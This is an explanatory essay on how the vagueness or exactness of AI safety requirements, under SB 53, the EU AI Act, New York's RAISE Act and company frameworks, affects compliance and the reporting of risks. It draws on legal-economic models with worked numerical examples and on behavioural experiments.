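# Vague and specific safety requirements in AI companies: effects on compliance and on raising concerns

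## Rules, standards and who applies them in an AI company

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems work under safety requirements set by statutes, by the policies on severe risk that the companies themselves publish, and by internal instructions that outsiders seldom see. These requirements vary widely in specificity, the degree to which a requirement fixes beforehand what counts as meeting it. A broad requirement says only that a company must manage catastrophic risk adequately, while an exact one names a test, a date and a score that stops a release. Specificity bears on what a company and its staff do to comply, and on whether someone who notices a risk tells anyone with the authority to act. Direct measurements of either inside AI companies are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from other industries and from legal and economic theory.

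### Rules and standards

Legal theorists place requirements on a scale. At one end is the rule, whose content somebody has fixed in advance, so that a breach shows without much judgement. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is the textbook case. At the other end is the standard, which states an aim or a quality ("drive at a reasonable speed") and leaves someone to judge, case by case, what it demanded. Lawyers call that freedom to judge discretion. (The documents that standards bodies issue are a different thing, best called technical standards.)

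Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, gave the distinction its usual economic form in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Under a rule, the lawmaker decides how fast is too fast on a wet road before anyone drives, while under a standard a court decides after the crash. A rule takes more work to write because the lawmaker must gather information and settle cases that may never arise. A standard takes more work to apply because the driver has to guess what a court will think, or pay a lawyer to guess, and the court then has to decide.

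Whether a rule costs less than a standard depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule, whose content is fixed in advance, costs F more to write than a standard but saves s on each later decision. After n decisions, the rule is cheaper overall if n × s exceeds F. In an invented example, if designing a good danger test costs $2 million and saves $50,000 on each release decision, the rule breaks even at the fortieth release. If models change so much that the test is useless after ten releases, the rule never breaks even.

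That last possibility is the usual argument against exact rules for AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for example that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, so regulation should start with mandatory transparency. The argument is reasonable for statutes, which cover a handful of companies and which legislatures amend slowly. It applies less well to instructions inside a company, where the same requirement comes up for every engineer on every model and the company can rewrite it without waiting for a vote, so n is probably larger and F smaller.

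Kaplow also separated the distinction between rules and standards from complexity, since either can be simple or complex. The length of a safety document is therefore a poor guide to its specificity, because fifty pages can still leave nearly everything for the people applying them to decide.

### The laws in late 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, face three layers of requirements, and the outermost is statute. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text. The act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Both thresholds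 are rules, because a company can tell from its computing records and accounts whether it exceeds them.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk is part rule and part standard. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The threshold of 50 people is easy to apply, but lawyers can argue for a long time about whether a risk was foreseeable and a contribution material.

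SB 53's central requirement is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). The act does not specify how exact the description must be or where a threshold must lie. General language about "due care" appears in the legislature's opening findings, which may influence how a court reads the act but impose no duty themselves. The New York State Senate put the same sentence about due care into the findings of its own bill.

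The company decides what its framework says, and the act requires the company to follow it. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A separate provision bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. There is no such exception for failing to comply, so a company that promised a test and forgot to run it has still broken its framework.

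This gives whoever drafts the framework a reason to keep its promises vague. If a company promises to run a named test fourteen days before every release, the Attorney General can check whether it did. A promise of "appropriate" testing carries the same maximum penalty, but a breach is far harder to prove. The act makes it somewhat harder to weaken a promise later, because a developer must review its framework every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new text with a justification. Read literally, though, the act lets a company loosen a promise as long as it publishes and explains the change.

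The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^25 operations, although the European AI Office may exempt a model above that line or include one below it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the regimes in a summary updated in July 2026. Companies have had to comply with the Act's provisions on such models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Much of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which describes steps companies can take to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined, and companies that don't sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which is a very open standard. For signatories, the Code comes close to a safe harbour, a stated course of conduct that the authority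 accepts as compliance.

The Code combines rules and standards. Signatories must define "measurable" tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Model evaluators should have "adequate" time with a model before release, for which the Code recommends at least twenty business days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass amendments to bring it closer to California's act. The amended act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's. As in California, large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. METR reads the New York act as requiring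 a more detailed framework than California's does.

New York has also assigned more people to review what companies write. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, implements the RAISE Act, and the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Penalties run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. SB 53 does not assign any agency to review companies' frameworks.

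Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an independent auditor every year begin only in 2028. The auditor will check whether the company followed the required procedures, including its own framework. METR points out that the statute does not require the auditor to assess whether the models are safe.

No federal statute displaces these state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), dated 29 November, lists the main attempts to displace them so far as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill's Democratic co-author is reworking it to override only state laws that are less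 strict.

### Published frameworks and internal policy

The second layer is companies' own safety frameworks, which predate the laws that now give them force. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company commits to add safeguards or halt. A typical threshold is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon.

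In December 2025, the companies' frameworks differed considerably in how specific they were. Microsoft classified models partly by whether they gave "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a weapon, and defended qualitative thresholds as flexible while understanding of the risks was still developing. xAI set out quantitative thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize", so the numbers commit it to less than they appear to. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model above its "High" threshold until safeguards had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed and approved the accounts of possible harm behind those thresholds. The same company usually writes a framework, is bound by it and is the first to judge what it means.

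The third layer is internal policy, which includes test plans, release checklists, security procedures and managers' instructions. Engineers probably rely on this layer for most of their work, but the law regulates it only lightly. SB 53 requires a company to describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its framework. The EU Code encourages signatories to communicate the framework clearly to their staff, but METR notes that it does not require them to. An engineer could follow a checklist exactly and never learn that it fell short of the framework that legally binds the company.

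The people in each layer have to fill in whatever the previous layer leaves open. The California legislature left the thresholds to the companies. A company that promises appropriate evaluations leaves its safety team to choose them, and the team may leave the choice to whoever is working on the project at the time. In Kaplow's account, a court supplies the missing content afterwards, and a judge in California would do so if the Attorney General sued. The AI Office has that role for the EU Act, and DIGIT and the Attorney General will share it in New York. Until one of them steps in, the company acts on its own interpretation, and the person who provides it may also be responsible for meeting a launch date.

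### Complying and flagging

Flagging means telling someone with authority, inside or outside the company, about a possible risk, error or breach. Flagging and compliance depend on different judgements, often made by different people, so a wording that improves compliance may not improve flagging.

The head of a testing team who wants to comply has to predict what an authority will later accept. If the requirement is vague, a nervous team head may take more care than the lawmaker wanted (over-compliance), and a hurried one may take less (under-compliance). A colleague who is uneasy about the test results has to judge whether something is wrong and whether anyone else will agree. Vagueness makes this harder because no breach is obvious and a manager can answer any complaint with a different opinion. A vague requirement could therefore lead to a lot of testing even though few people raise concerns.

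Exact wording could cause the opposite problem. Staff would notice a missed date at once, but they might keep quiet about a danger that the requirement omits, since nobody has broken a rule. The company might also run only the required test. Legal protection increases the difference somewhat, because SB 53 protects certain employees who report a violation of the act as well as those who report a grave danger, and a company violates the act if it fails to follow its own framework.

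### One requirement in three wordings

A single example makes this easier to follow. Suppose a company adopts one of three versions of a requirement to test models before release:

- Broad: "test adequately".
- List-based: "test for each listed danger and justify the tests chosen".
- Exact: "run test T at least 14 days before release and stop if the score exceeds 50%".

The company lists three dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. On 20 June the team ran T, a test of biological knowledge, and the model scored 41%. The team also ran a test for loss of control, and wrote a paragraph to justify each choice. Nobody tested for cyberattacks. Release is due on 30 June, but an engineer on the team thinks the company should delay it.

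| Wording | What the engineer can say the company breached | What a manager can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | The testing was inadequate, because it left out cyberattacks and came late. | The team considered it adequate. |
| List-based | The file has no test and no justification for cyberattacks. The other justifications look thin. | On the missing test, very little. On the others, that the reasons suffice. |
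| Exact | T ran 10 days before release instead of 14. | On the date, nothing. On cyberattacks, that the requirement does not mention them. |

The missing cyberattack test is surely the more serious failure, but it is a plain breach only under the list-based wording. Under the exact wording, the engineer can prove only the loss of four days, which may have done no harm. Under the broad wording, the engineer may raise both points but cannot prove that either is a breach.

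If the score were 52% instead, the exact wording would stop the release, whatever anyone thought of the model. Under the broad wording, a manager could decide that 52% is tolerable. The list-based wording would require the team to test and explain itself, but would not stop a release after a bad result. SB 53's framework duty is closest to the list-based wording, because it specifies the subjects a company must address but lets the company decide how to address them.

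Even with the exact wording, someone must decide whether the old score still counts if the team keeps training the model after 20 June, and how hard the testers must try to draw out what the model can do. A team that puts little effort into prompting might record 49% where a more determined team would have found 60%. Unless the instructions for T settle these points, an engineer who suspects the testers made too little effort can report a disagreement about method but not a breach.

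## Why uncertainty about a requirement can raise or lower care

A vague requirement can make a team over-comply or under-comply. A standard model in law and economics predicts either response, depending mainly on how wide the uncertainty is and how large a penalty the team expects.

The model comes from *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984). *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, sets out the mathematics. Their examples are railways, polluting factories and antitrust, so applying the model to AI companies is an extrapolation.

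### The choice a developer faces

The simplest version has a fixed penalty. A developer chooses an amount of care x, which costs x. An authority later decides that the requirement was s, and the developer pays a penalty D if x was below s. When it chooses, the developer has only a rough idea of s. Suppose its beliefs follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean m and standard deviation σ, so that a larger σ means a vaguer requirement. The developer picks the x that minimises its expected cost:

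x + D × P(s > x)

One more unit of care costs 1 and lowers the chance of a penalty by f(x), the height of the bell curve at x, saving D × f(x). A narrow, tall curve tends to raise care because a little care beyond the mean removes most of the chance of a penalty, while a wide, flat curve tends to lower care because each extra unit reduces that chance only slightly.

Calfee and Craswell derive the same two forces in a more general setting. Their x is a harmful activity, such as the risk that a railway's sparks will set fire to fields, so a higher x means less care. L(x) is the expected harm and F(x) the probability that a court holds the defendant liable for all of it. At the socially best level x*, the defendant's incentive to increase the activity is

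[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

The first term is the extra harm that the defendant will probably never pay for, because the court may find no violation. The second is the gain from slightly reducing the activity, which lowers the chance of paying for any of the harm. The defendant under-complies if the first term is larger and over-complies if the second is larger.

### A worked example

In an invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, the developer expects a requirement of about m = 10 and the penalty is D = 20. If everyone knows that the requirement is exactly 10, the developer spends 10 to avoid paying 20. If the requirement is uncertain, with σ = 1, the developer adds care until D × f(x) falls to 1, where the height of the curve, f(x), is 0.05. The curve falls to that height 2.04 above its mean, so the developer spends about 12.0 on care.

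| Spread σ | Care chosen | Chance of a penalty | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 2% | 12.5 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 17% | 18.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 89% | 17.9 |

The zero in the last row is correct. The highest point of a bell curve is about 0.4/σ, which at σ = 8 is just under 0.05. Multiplying that by 20 gives 0.997, the most that a unit of care can save, and each unit costs 1. The developer therefore does better to spend nothing and accept an 89% chance of the penalty.

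Care drops to zero earlier than that. It peaks near σ = 4.8 and has fallen only to 14.5 by σ = 6. At that point the developer's expected total cost is about 19.0 whether it takes care of 14.5 and runs a 23% risk of the penalty, or takes none and runs a 95% risk. If the requirement gets any vaguer, it takes none. Care falls straight from 14.5 to zero because a few units of care would leave the developer far below the likely requirement and barely reduce its risk of the penalty.

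The shape of the distribution partly explains this collapse in care. A normal distribution assigns some probability to requirements below zero, so at σ = 8 a developer that does nothing still passes 11% of the time. If the requirement can never be below zero, a developer that does nothing is always penalized, and care still collapses, but only once σ is close to 7.

The care above 10 in the middle rows is defensive over-compliance, which the developer undertakes to lower the chance of a penalty. It may also make the model safer, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this. For example, a second legal review of the test file could reduce D × P(s > x) as much as adding a missing cyberattack test would. Calfee and Craswell also show that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to over-comply, so a risk-averse decision-maker would add more margin than the table shows.

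### When the expected penalty is small

D is the penalty a developer expects if it falls short, so it depends on the chance that the authority finds out. With a fine of 40, D is 40 if the authority detects every shortfall, 20 if it detects half of them, and 12 if it detects 30%. The average requirement is still 10.

| Spread σ | Care when D = 40 | Care when D = 20 | Care when D = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
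| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 14.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 19.4 | 0 | 0 |

With a clear requirement, a 30% chance of detection is enough to make the developer comply, because the expected penalty of 12 exceeds the cost of complying. With slight vagueness (σ = 1), that chance is too low, because taking care costs the developer at least 12.2 in expectation and doing nothing costs 12. The same vagueness makes a developer over-comply if it is closely watched and take no care if it is loosely watched.

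Making the vague requirement stricter can also reduce care. If σ is 5 and D is 20, raising the average requirement from 10 to 12 cuts the developer's care from 14.8 to zero. Calfee and Craswell warn of a related paradox, in which slightly tightening an uncertain standard increases under-compliance.

Over-compliance also depends on the penalty jumping at the legal threshold, so that a developer who narrowly misses it faces a large penalty. Calfee and Craswell compare this with a rule under which a defendant pays only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused. Under that rule, the penalty for a narrow miss is close to zero, and uncertainty can only produce under-compliance. SB 53's penalty depends on severity, so if courts impose very small penalties for small departures from a framework, developers will have little reason to do more than it requires.

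Calfee and Craswell find that when a company pays only after an accident, under-compliance is most likely if the right level of care removes nearly all of the risk, because the expected damages are then small. Removing nearly all of the risk is roughly the aim for the worst AI risks, which is a good argument for penalising a breach whether or not any harm follows, as SB 53 does.

### A laboratory test

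*Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) tested the prediction with people. According to Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, participants chose a position on a sliding scale and saw the payoffs for each position in numbers and on a graph. Hoeppner and Lyhs varied how widely the permitted threshold could move. Only when variability was low did participants choose less of the activity than would have been best under an efficient standard (over-compliance). As variability increased further, they chose more than would have been best (under-compliance).

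Care therefore rose and then fell, roughly as the model predicts. Two other results are harder to reconcile with a developer who calculates the best choice. Compliant choices became steadily rarer as variability grew, and even minimal variability made individuals' choices so erratic that the standard no longer coordinated them. An average may therefore predict little about any one company, which matters because only a few companies train frontier models.

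The participants could also see the payoffs for every choice, which no safety team can. The experiment shows how people respond to odds they are given, but a team reading the word "adequate" has to guess the odds first, and it may guess in its own favor.

### Care and the chance of acceptance

Calfee and Craswell judge behaviour by its distance from the socially best level. In *Probabilistic Compliance*, Raskolnikov (2017) objects that for many laws nobody knows what that level is. His main example is American tax law, which gives favourable treatment to some company sales only if the seller transfers "substantially all" of its assets. No theory gives the ideal percentage. He proposes to measure compliance by the probability that an authority would accept what a company did, which lawyers already estimate for their clients.

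The two measures can give very different results. Raskolnikov reran one of Calfee and Craswell's simulations, in which the best level of a harmful activity was 500. The actor chose 497 at a spread of 1 and 500 at a spread of 400. These choices are almost the same on the older measure, but the first was nearly certain to pass, while the second had a 50% chance. At a spread of 100, the actor over-complied by choosing 407, which had an 82% chance of passing.

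The chance of acceptance fell as uncertainty rose throughout that simulation, and Raskolnikov found the same in most of the others. The pattern did not hold in nine of 40 scenarios, but he discounts those because the spread was so wide that even an actor who made no effort had at least an 8% chance of passing, and he thinks real legal uncertainty is rarely like that. He criticizes the variance in Hoeppner and Lyhs's experiment on similar grounds. In the worked example above, the chance of acceptance also falls as uncertainty rises, from 100% to 98%, 83% and 11%, while care goes from 10 to 12.0, 14.8 and 0.

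For dangerous AI models, the amount of care is surely the more important of the two numbers. Raskolnikov argues that regulators are mistaken to keep the law vague to frighten companies into caution, because clearer law tends to produce positions that are more likely to be legal. But he says he has not shown that more compliant positions are better for society, which weakens his criticism. If regulators want more testing, moderate vagueness does increase it in the worked example, up to a spread of about 5. Their main problem is that they can't observe how uncertain a company is, and at a spread a little above 6 the company does no testing.

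Raskolnikov argues that lawyers advising on a vague requirement gradually converge on one reading, while their clients press them to approve less and less effort to comply. Unless a regulator steps in, interpretations become more lenient. His evidence is from tax practice, but the pressure probably exists wherever lawyers compete for clients. A regulator can respond by clarifying the law or by repeating that it remains unsettled. New York's DIGIT could do either, but California has no such office.

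### Why companies may prefer a clear and stricter rule

The worked example also shows a reason companies might dislike vagueness. At σ = 5, the developer's expected cost is 18.2, with 14.8 from care and 3.3 from expected penalties (figures are rounded). The developer would be better off under a clear rule that required 15 or even 18 units of care, although the vague requirement averages only 10. An authority that wanted 14.8 units of care could require exactly that amount and save the developer the 3.3 in expected penalties.

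More vagueness doesn't always raise a developer's expected cost. Moving from σ = 5 to σ = 8 lowers it slightly, to 17.9, because a developer that has given up on taking care benefits from the chance that the requirement will turn out to be almost nothing. Baker and Raskolnikov also find that uncertainty can help or hurt in models with a fixed penalty and untargeted enforcement.

The result is firmer when enforcers pursue the worst violations first, or when penalties grow with the size of the shortfall. Suppose a company takes care of 10 and pays 2 for every unit by which it falls short. If the requirement is certain to be 10, it pays nothing. If the requirement is equally likely to be 5 or 15, it pays 10 half the time, an average of 5, because it gets no reward for exceeding the requirement when it is 5. Uncertainty about what the law means therefore harms the company, as does uncertainty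 about the facts, such as an inspector's measurement error. Uncertainty about the rate of inspection or the size of the fine does no harm if the average stays the same.

Baker and Raskolnikov connect this with a Grant Thornton survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, three-quarters of which said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. The survey fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Businesses could say yes without having to pay the higher taxes, and as Baker and Raskolnikov acknowledge, firms have other reasons to avoid risk, such as cautious managers or a shortage of cash.

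The preference reverses when a company needs advance approval from a cautious regulator. Such a regulator approves only plans that clearly exceed what it thinks the law requires, so a vaguer law gives the company a better chance of getting a regulator who reads it leniently. Similarly, a product team inside an AI company that needs a safety committee's approval might do better under loose criteria. If so, the company's lawyers would want clear requirements from the state, while its product teams would want vague ones from the safety committee.

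Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) defend vagueness on different grounds in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*. They argue that a single clear requirement leads companies to take the same level of care even when their costs of doing so are very different. Uncertainty makes the threshold less sharp, so companies with lower costs take more care. A company that doesn't know what counts as "reasonable" will also reason partly from its own situation, so one with low costs will assume that the average cost is low and that the requirement is high. Each company ends up closer to the level of care that suits it, without the state having to learn anyone's costs.

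This result is theoretical, and it probably matters less for frontier AI than for drivers or doctors. AI companies publish their frameworks, so each can see what its rivals promise and has less need to guess based on its own position. There are also few enough companies that the authorities could ask them about costs directly. The benefit also depends on companies forming honest beliefs about what the law requires.

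### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

The model has a single decision-maker, but an AI company has several, and each expects a different penalty. A general counsel who thinks about lawsuits and reputation might act as if D were 40. A release manager who is mainly responsible for the launch date might act as if it were 12. At σ = 5, the counsel would choose care of 17.6 and the manager none, even though both read the same wording and hold the same beliefs about it. The company's behaviour would therefore depend on who makes the final decision. An engineer who flags a gap in the testing is proposing more care, and could expect the counsel to welcome the suggestion and the manager to show little interest. A clear requirement of 10 would lead both to choose the same level of care.

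People may not calculate this way. UniDistance Suisse, a Swiss university, describes a laboratory experiment in which compliance was high whether a legal norm demanded generosity or selfishness, which suggests that people treat the law as an obligation as well as a possible penalty. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) found that participants stole far less often than they would have if they cared only about expected payoffs. Safety staff presumably also have their own reasons to test a model. In practice, care is therefore unlikely to fall to zero, though a sense of obligation has less effect when nobody can say what the obligation is.

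The size of the penalty is also uncertain. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. If delaying a release costs more than that, the fine alone would not persuade a calculating company to wait, however clear the requirement. Yet companies published frameworks before any law required it. Reputation, customers and employees must therefore account for much of D, unless the companies are acting on something other than calculation. Outsiders cannot easily estimate the effect of any of these, so it is hard to say which column of the penalty table an AI company belongs in.

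In the model, a rare large fine also has the same effect as a frequent small one if the average fine is the same. But in the experiment reported in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015), potential violators responded strongly to the probability of punishment and did not respond to the size of the sanction. If managers are similar, checking more often would increase care more than raising the fine would.

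Larger fines may also make punishment less likely. In Feess and colleagues' experiment, participants acting as judges punished suspected wrongdoers less often when fines and uncertainty were both high, and they worried far more about punishing the innocent than someone maximising their payoff would. Baumann and Friehe, however, found that how often people punished depended on the quality of the evidence and not on the size of the sanction. Neither experiment used real judges, but both suggest that people punish less often when they are less sure of guilt, so a vague requirement may lower D as well as widen σ.

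Calfee and Craswell's assumption that somebody knows the correct level of care fits AI worst. They can ask whether behaviour is too careful or too careless because their model has a best level, and the law may aim at it. For a new AI model, neither the developer nor the Attorney General knows how much testing would be enough. A developer that writes its own framework can also lower m instead of raising x.

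Finally, in the model, more care always reduces the chance of a penalty. Further testing of an AI model might not, because it could reveal a dangerous capability that obliges the company to add safeguards or stop the release. If the company goes ahead anyway, the test result is evidence of a breach that would not have existed without the test. A company that worries mainly about penalties could therefore spend more on documentation and legal review, which don't carry this risk, and less on looking for dangers.

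## What experiments show about vague and specific instructions

In Calfee and Craswell's model, a developer doesn't know exactly what it must do to meet a requirement, but it guesses honestly. Experiments suggest that people guess less honestly when one answer benefits them more than another. Experimenters have also looked for side effects that exact wording would not have on a purely calculating developer.

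Feldman and Smith (2013), in *Behavioral Equity*, describe a problem with each kind of instruction. Vague wording lets people interpret it in their own favor, even when they mean to obey the law. Specific wording prevents some of this, but it can also weaken people's own desire to do a job well, an effect economists call crowding out. They therefore distinguish performance (doing the job better than the instruction demands) from compliance (doing what it demands) and evasion. Almost all participants in the experiments below were students, online workers or professionals outside AI, so applying the results to AI companies is an extrapolation.

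### Reading a requirement in one's own favour

Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, used a dictator game, in which one participant (the dictator) divides money and the other has to accept the result. The dictator could choose a fairly even split or an unfair option, which gave the recipient a smaller amount and only if they won a lottery with a 50% chance of winning. Some dictators knew the odds of the lottery and others did not, but the actual odds were the same for all recipients.

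Although people usually dislike unknown odds, dictators chose the unfair option more often when the odds were unknown, and they overestimated how much the recipient could expect to get. The increase in unfair choices disappeared when Haisley and Weber held dictators to the view of unknown odds they had taken earlier, before they had a reason to prefer a particular view. This suggests that a safety team should define adequate testing in writing before it has a model to release, because a launch date gives the team a reason to accept fewer tests.

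Experiments have had mixed results on whether paying people for accuracy reduces self-serving bias. Association for Psychological Science's *Ambiguous Situations Make It Easier to Justify Ethical Transgressions* describes two experiments by Andrea Pittarello and colleagues, who asked participants to report the number on the die nearest to a marked point. Participants misreported in their own favour mainly when the point was almost midway between two dice. According to Medical Xpress (2015), this effect did not appear when participants were paid for accuracy. But Haisley and Weber (2005), in *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, an earlier version of their paper, found that the estimates of dictators (participants who decide how to split money with someone else) stayed biased even with a reward for accuracy.

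The two results are compatible because Pittarello's accuracy payment replaced the reason to cheat, while the dictators in Haisley and Weber's experiment could still profit from being unfair. If that explains the difference, paying an AI evaluator a bonus for accurate risk estimates would improve those estimates less than removing any bonus that depends on the launch.

Muharam's bachelor's thesis notes that researchers disagree about whether unknown odds are worse than known ones. Haisley and Weber found that they were, but Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2018) did not find this difference. People may use any uncertainty as an excuse. If so, even when a requirement is clear, they could still use their uncertainty about whether the model is dangerous.

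Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, tested how ambiguity affects obedience to an explicit rule. They asked 1,620 American online workers to move a circle past an on-screen traffic light. Each participant started with 20 points, worth £1, and lost a point every second until the circle reached the finish. The instructions stated that "the rule is to wait until the traffic light turns green", and participants knew that nobody would punish a violation.

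Among participants whose light went straight from red to green after 12 seconds, 58% waited. Among those whose light turned yellow after 9 seconds and green after 12, only 39% waited. Moving on yellow saved at most three points, or 15 pence. Molleman and colleagues had not predicted the direction of the effect, because ambiguity could also have made people more cautious.

The rule was worded the same way in both versions, and yellow is clearly different from green. The yellow light only made a breach look less like a breach, so people can also find excuses for breaking an exact rule when the facts are borderline. Suppose an AI company must stop a release when a model scores above 50% on a test, and the model scores 50.4%. A manager who wants to launch might call that a pass within the margin of error, although the rule doesn't include one.

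Some participants first saw what an earlier participant had done. With no yellow light, compliance fell from 58% to 47% if that person had jumped the red light at once, and to 39% if the person had moved after 9 seconds. It rose only slightly, to 64%, if the person had waited for green. Combining the yellow light with someone who moved after 9 seconds lowered compliance barely more than either did alone, which suggests that many people comply until they find one excuse not to. In the condition with the lowest compliance, 31% still waited for green. *Determinants of Rule Breaking in Adolescence* reports strong effects of ambiguity and of rule-breaking peers in a similar task with adolescents.

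Molleman and colleagues asked another 1,606 people how socially appropriate each action was. They disapproved less of bending the rule when it was ambiguous. An engineer who sees a colleague take a shortcut under a vague requirement may similarly not think of it as something to report, or may worry about accusing someone who has done nothing wrong.

### Other people's conduct and the effect of wording

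Vague wording may have little effect on compliance by itself. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, found that specific rules and vague standards had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms. The wording made a difference when participants had that information, and a norm of disobeying had a much greater effect than a norm of obeying. Molleman and colleagues likewise found that bad examples had a greater effect than good ones. In a second study, Feldman and Harel found that legal ambiguity interacted with self-interest much as it had with social norms.

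The word "adequate" could therefore work well in one AI team and badly in another. A new engineer who learns that the last three models were released with thin test files will probably take "adequate" to mean thin. If the previous team tested thoroughly, the engineer might take the same word to require a lot of testing, although these experiments suggest that good examples have less influence than bad ones.

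In *The Effect of Specific and General Rules on Ethical Decisions* (2015), Mulder, Jordan and Rink found that people made more ethical decisions under specific rules than under general ones, because breaking a specific rule was harder to rationalise.

### Examples and attention

Specific wording can also help people who have no wish to bend a requirement, by showing them what to look for. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, tested this by asking participants to edit a document. The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, meaning that it varied three things independently and so had eight groups:

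- Specificity: the instructions were general, or they gave examples of types of error to correct.
- Good faith: the instructions either appealed to the participant's good faith or did not.
- Monitoring: the participant either did or did not expect someone to review the work.

Participants could edit as much or as little as they liked, so Boussalis and colleagues could measure compliance (correcting what the instructions asked for) separately from performance (which included useful work beyond that). They predicted that specific instructions combined with monitoring would improve compliance but harm performance and trust. They expected specific instructions combined with an appeal to good faith to do better, because these would give people clear goals and strengthen their sense of commitment.

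Participants performed better with specific instructions than with vague ones. This is some evidence against the common worry that people given detailed instructions do only the minimum.

Even if specific instructions work better overall, they could help less when people expect a review, so the harm that Boussalis and colleagues predicted is still possible.

The detailed instructions were also less definite than a rule, because they gave examples of errors but did not say that correcting those errors would be enough. Korobkin (2000) explains in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* that when a court lists the factors it will consider in applying a standard, the requirement becomes more like a rule because people know which facts matter. It is still a standard, because nobody has said how to weigh the factors. The editing instructions were roughly this kind of standard, with examples instead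 of a list of factors.

If an AI company told staff to test adequately for severe risks, "including" biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, its instruction would be close to the version that succeeded in the experiment. The experiment gives some reason to hope that a team told this would do better work than a team told only to test adequately. It gives no such reason for a team told to run test T and stop if the result is above 50%, because that team can consider itself finished once it has run T.

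### When the threshold is exact but the evidence is not

An exact threshold leaves the evidence open to interpretation. Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) tested whether replacing a vague verbal disclosure threshold with a stricter numerical one would lead to less aggressive reporting by tax professionals, who often have an incentive to favour the client. The number limited how generously the professionals could interpret the threshold, but they could still get the client's position past it by judging the evidence more favourably.

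The closest equivalent in AI is a threshold for a risk that someone has to estimate. If a company promises to halt when the chance of severe misuse exceeds 1%, a person who wants to launch can argue that the chance is 0.8%, and no test will show that this is wrong. A test score is harder to adjust because a computer records it. But after a bad result, a team can still decide that some questions were flawed, the run was unusual, or the test exaggerates what the model could do in practice.

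A number still helps a colleague who disagrees. Two engineers who argue over whether a risk is "acceptable" may never find out what they disagree about. If one estimates the risk at 0.8% and the other at 5%, they can see how far apart they are, which prompts each to explain their figure. The company would need to record both estimates, and preferably collect them before either engineer knows which answer would delay the launch.

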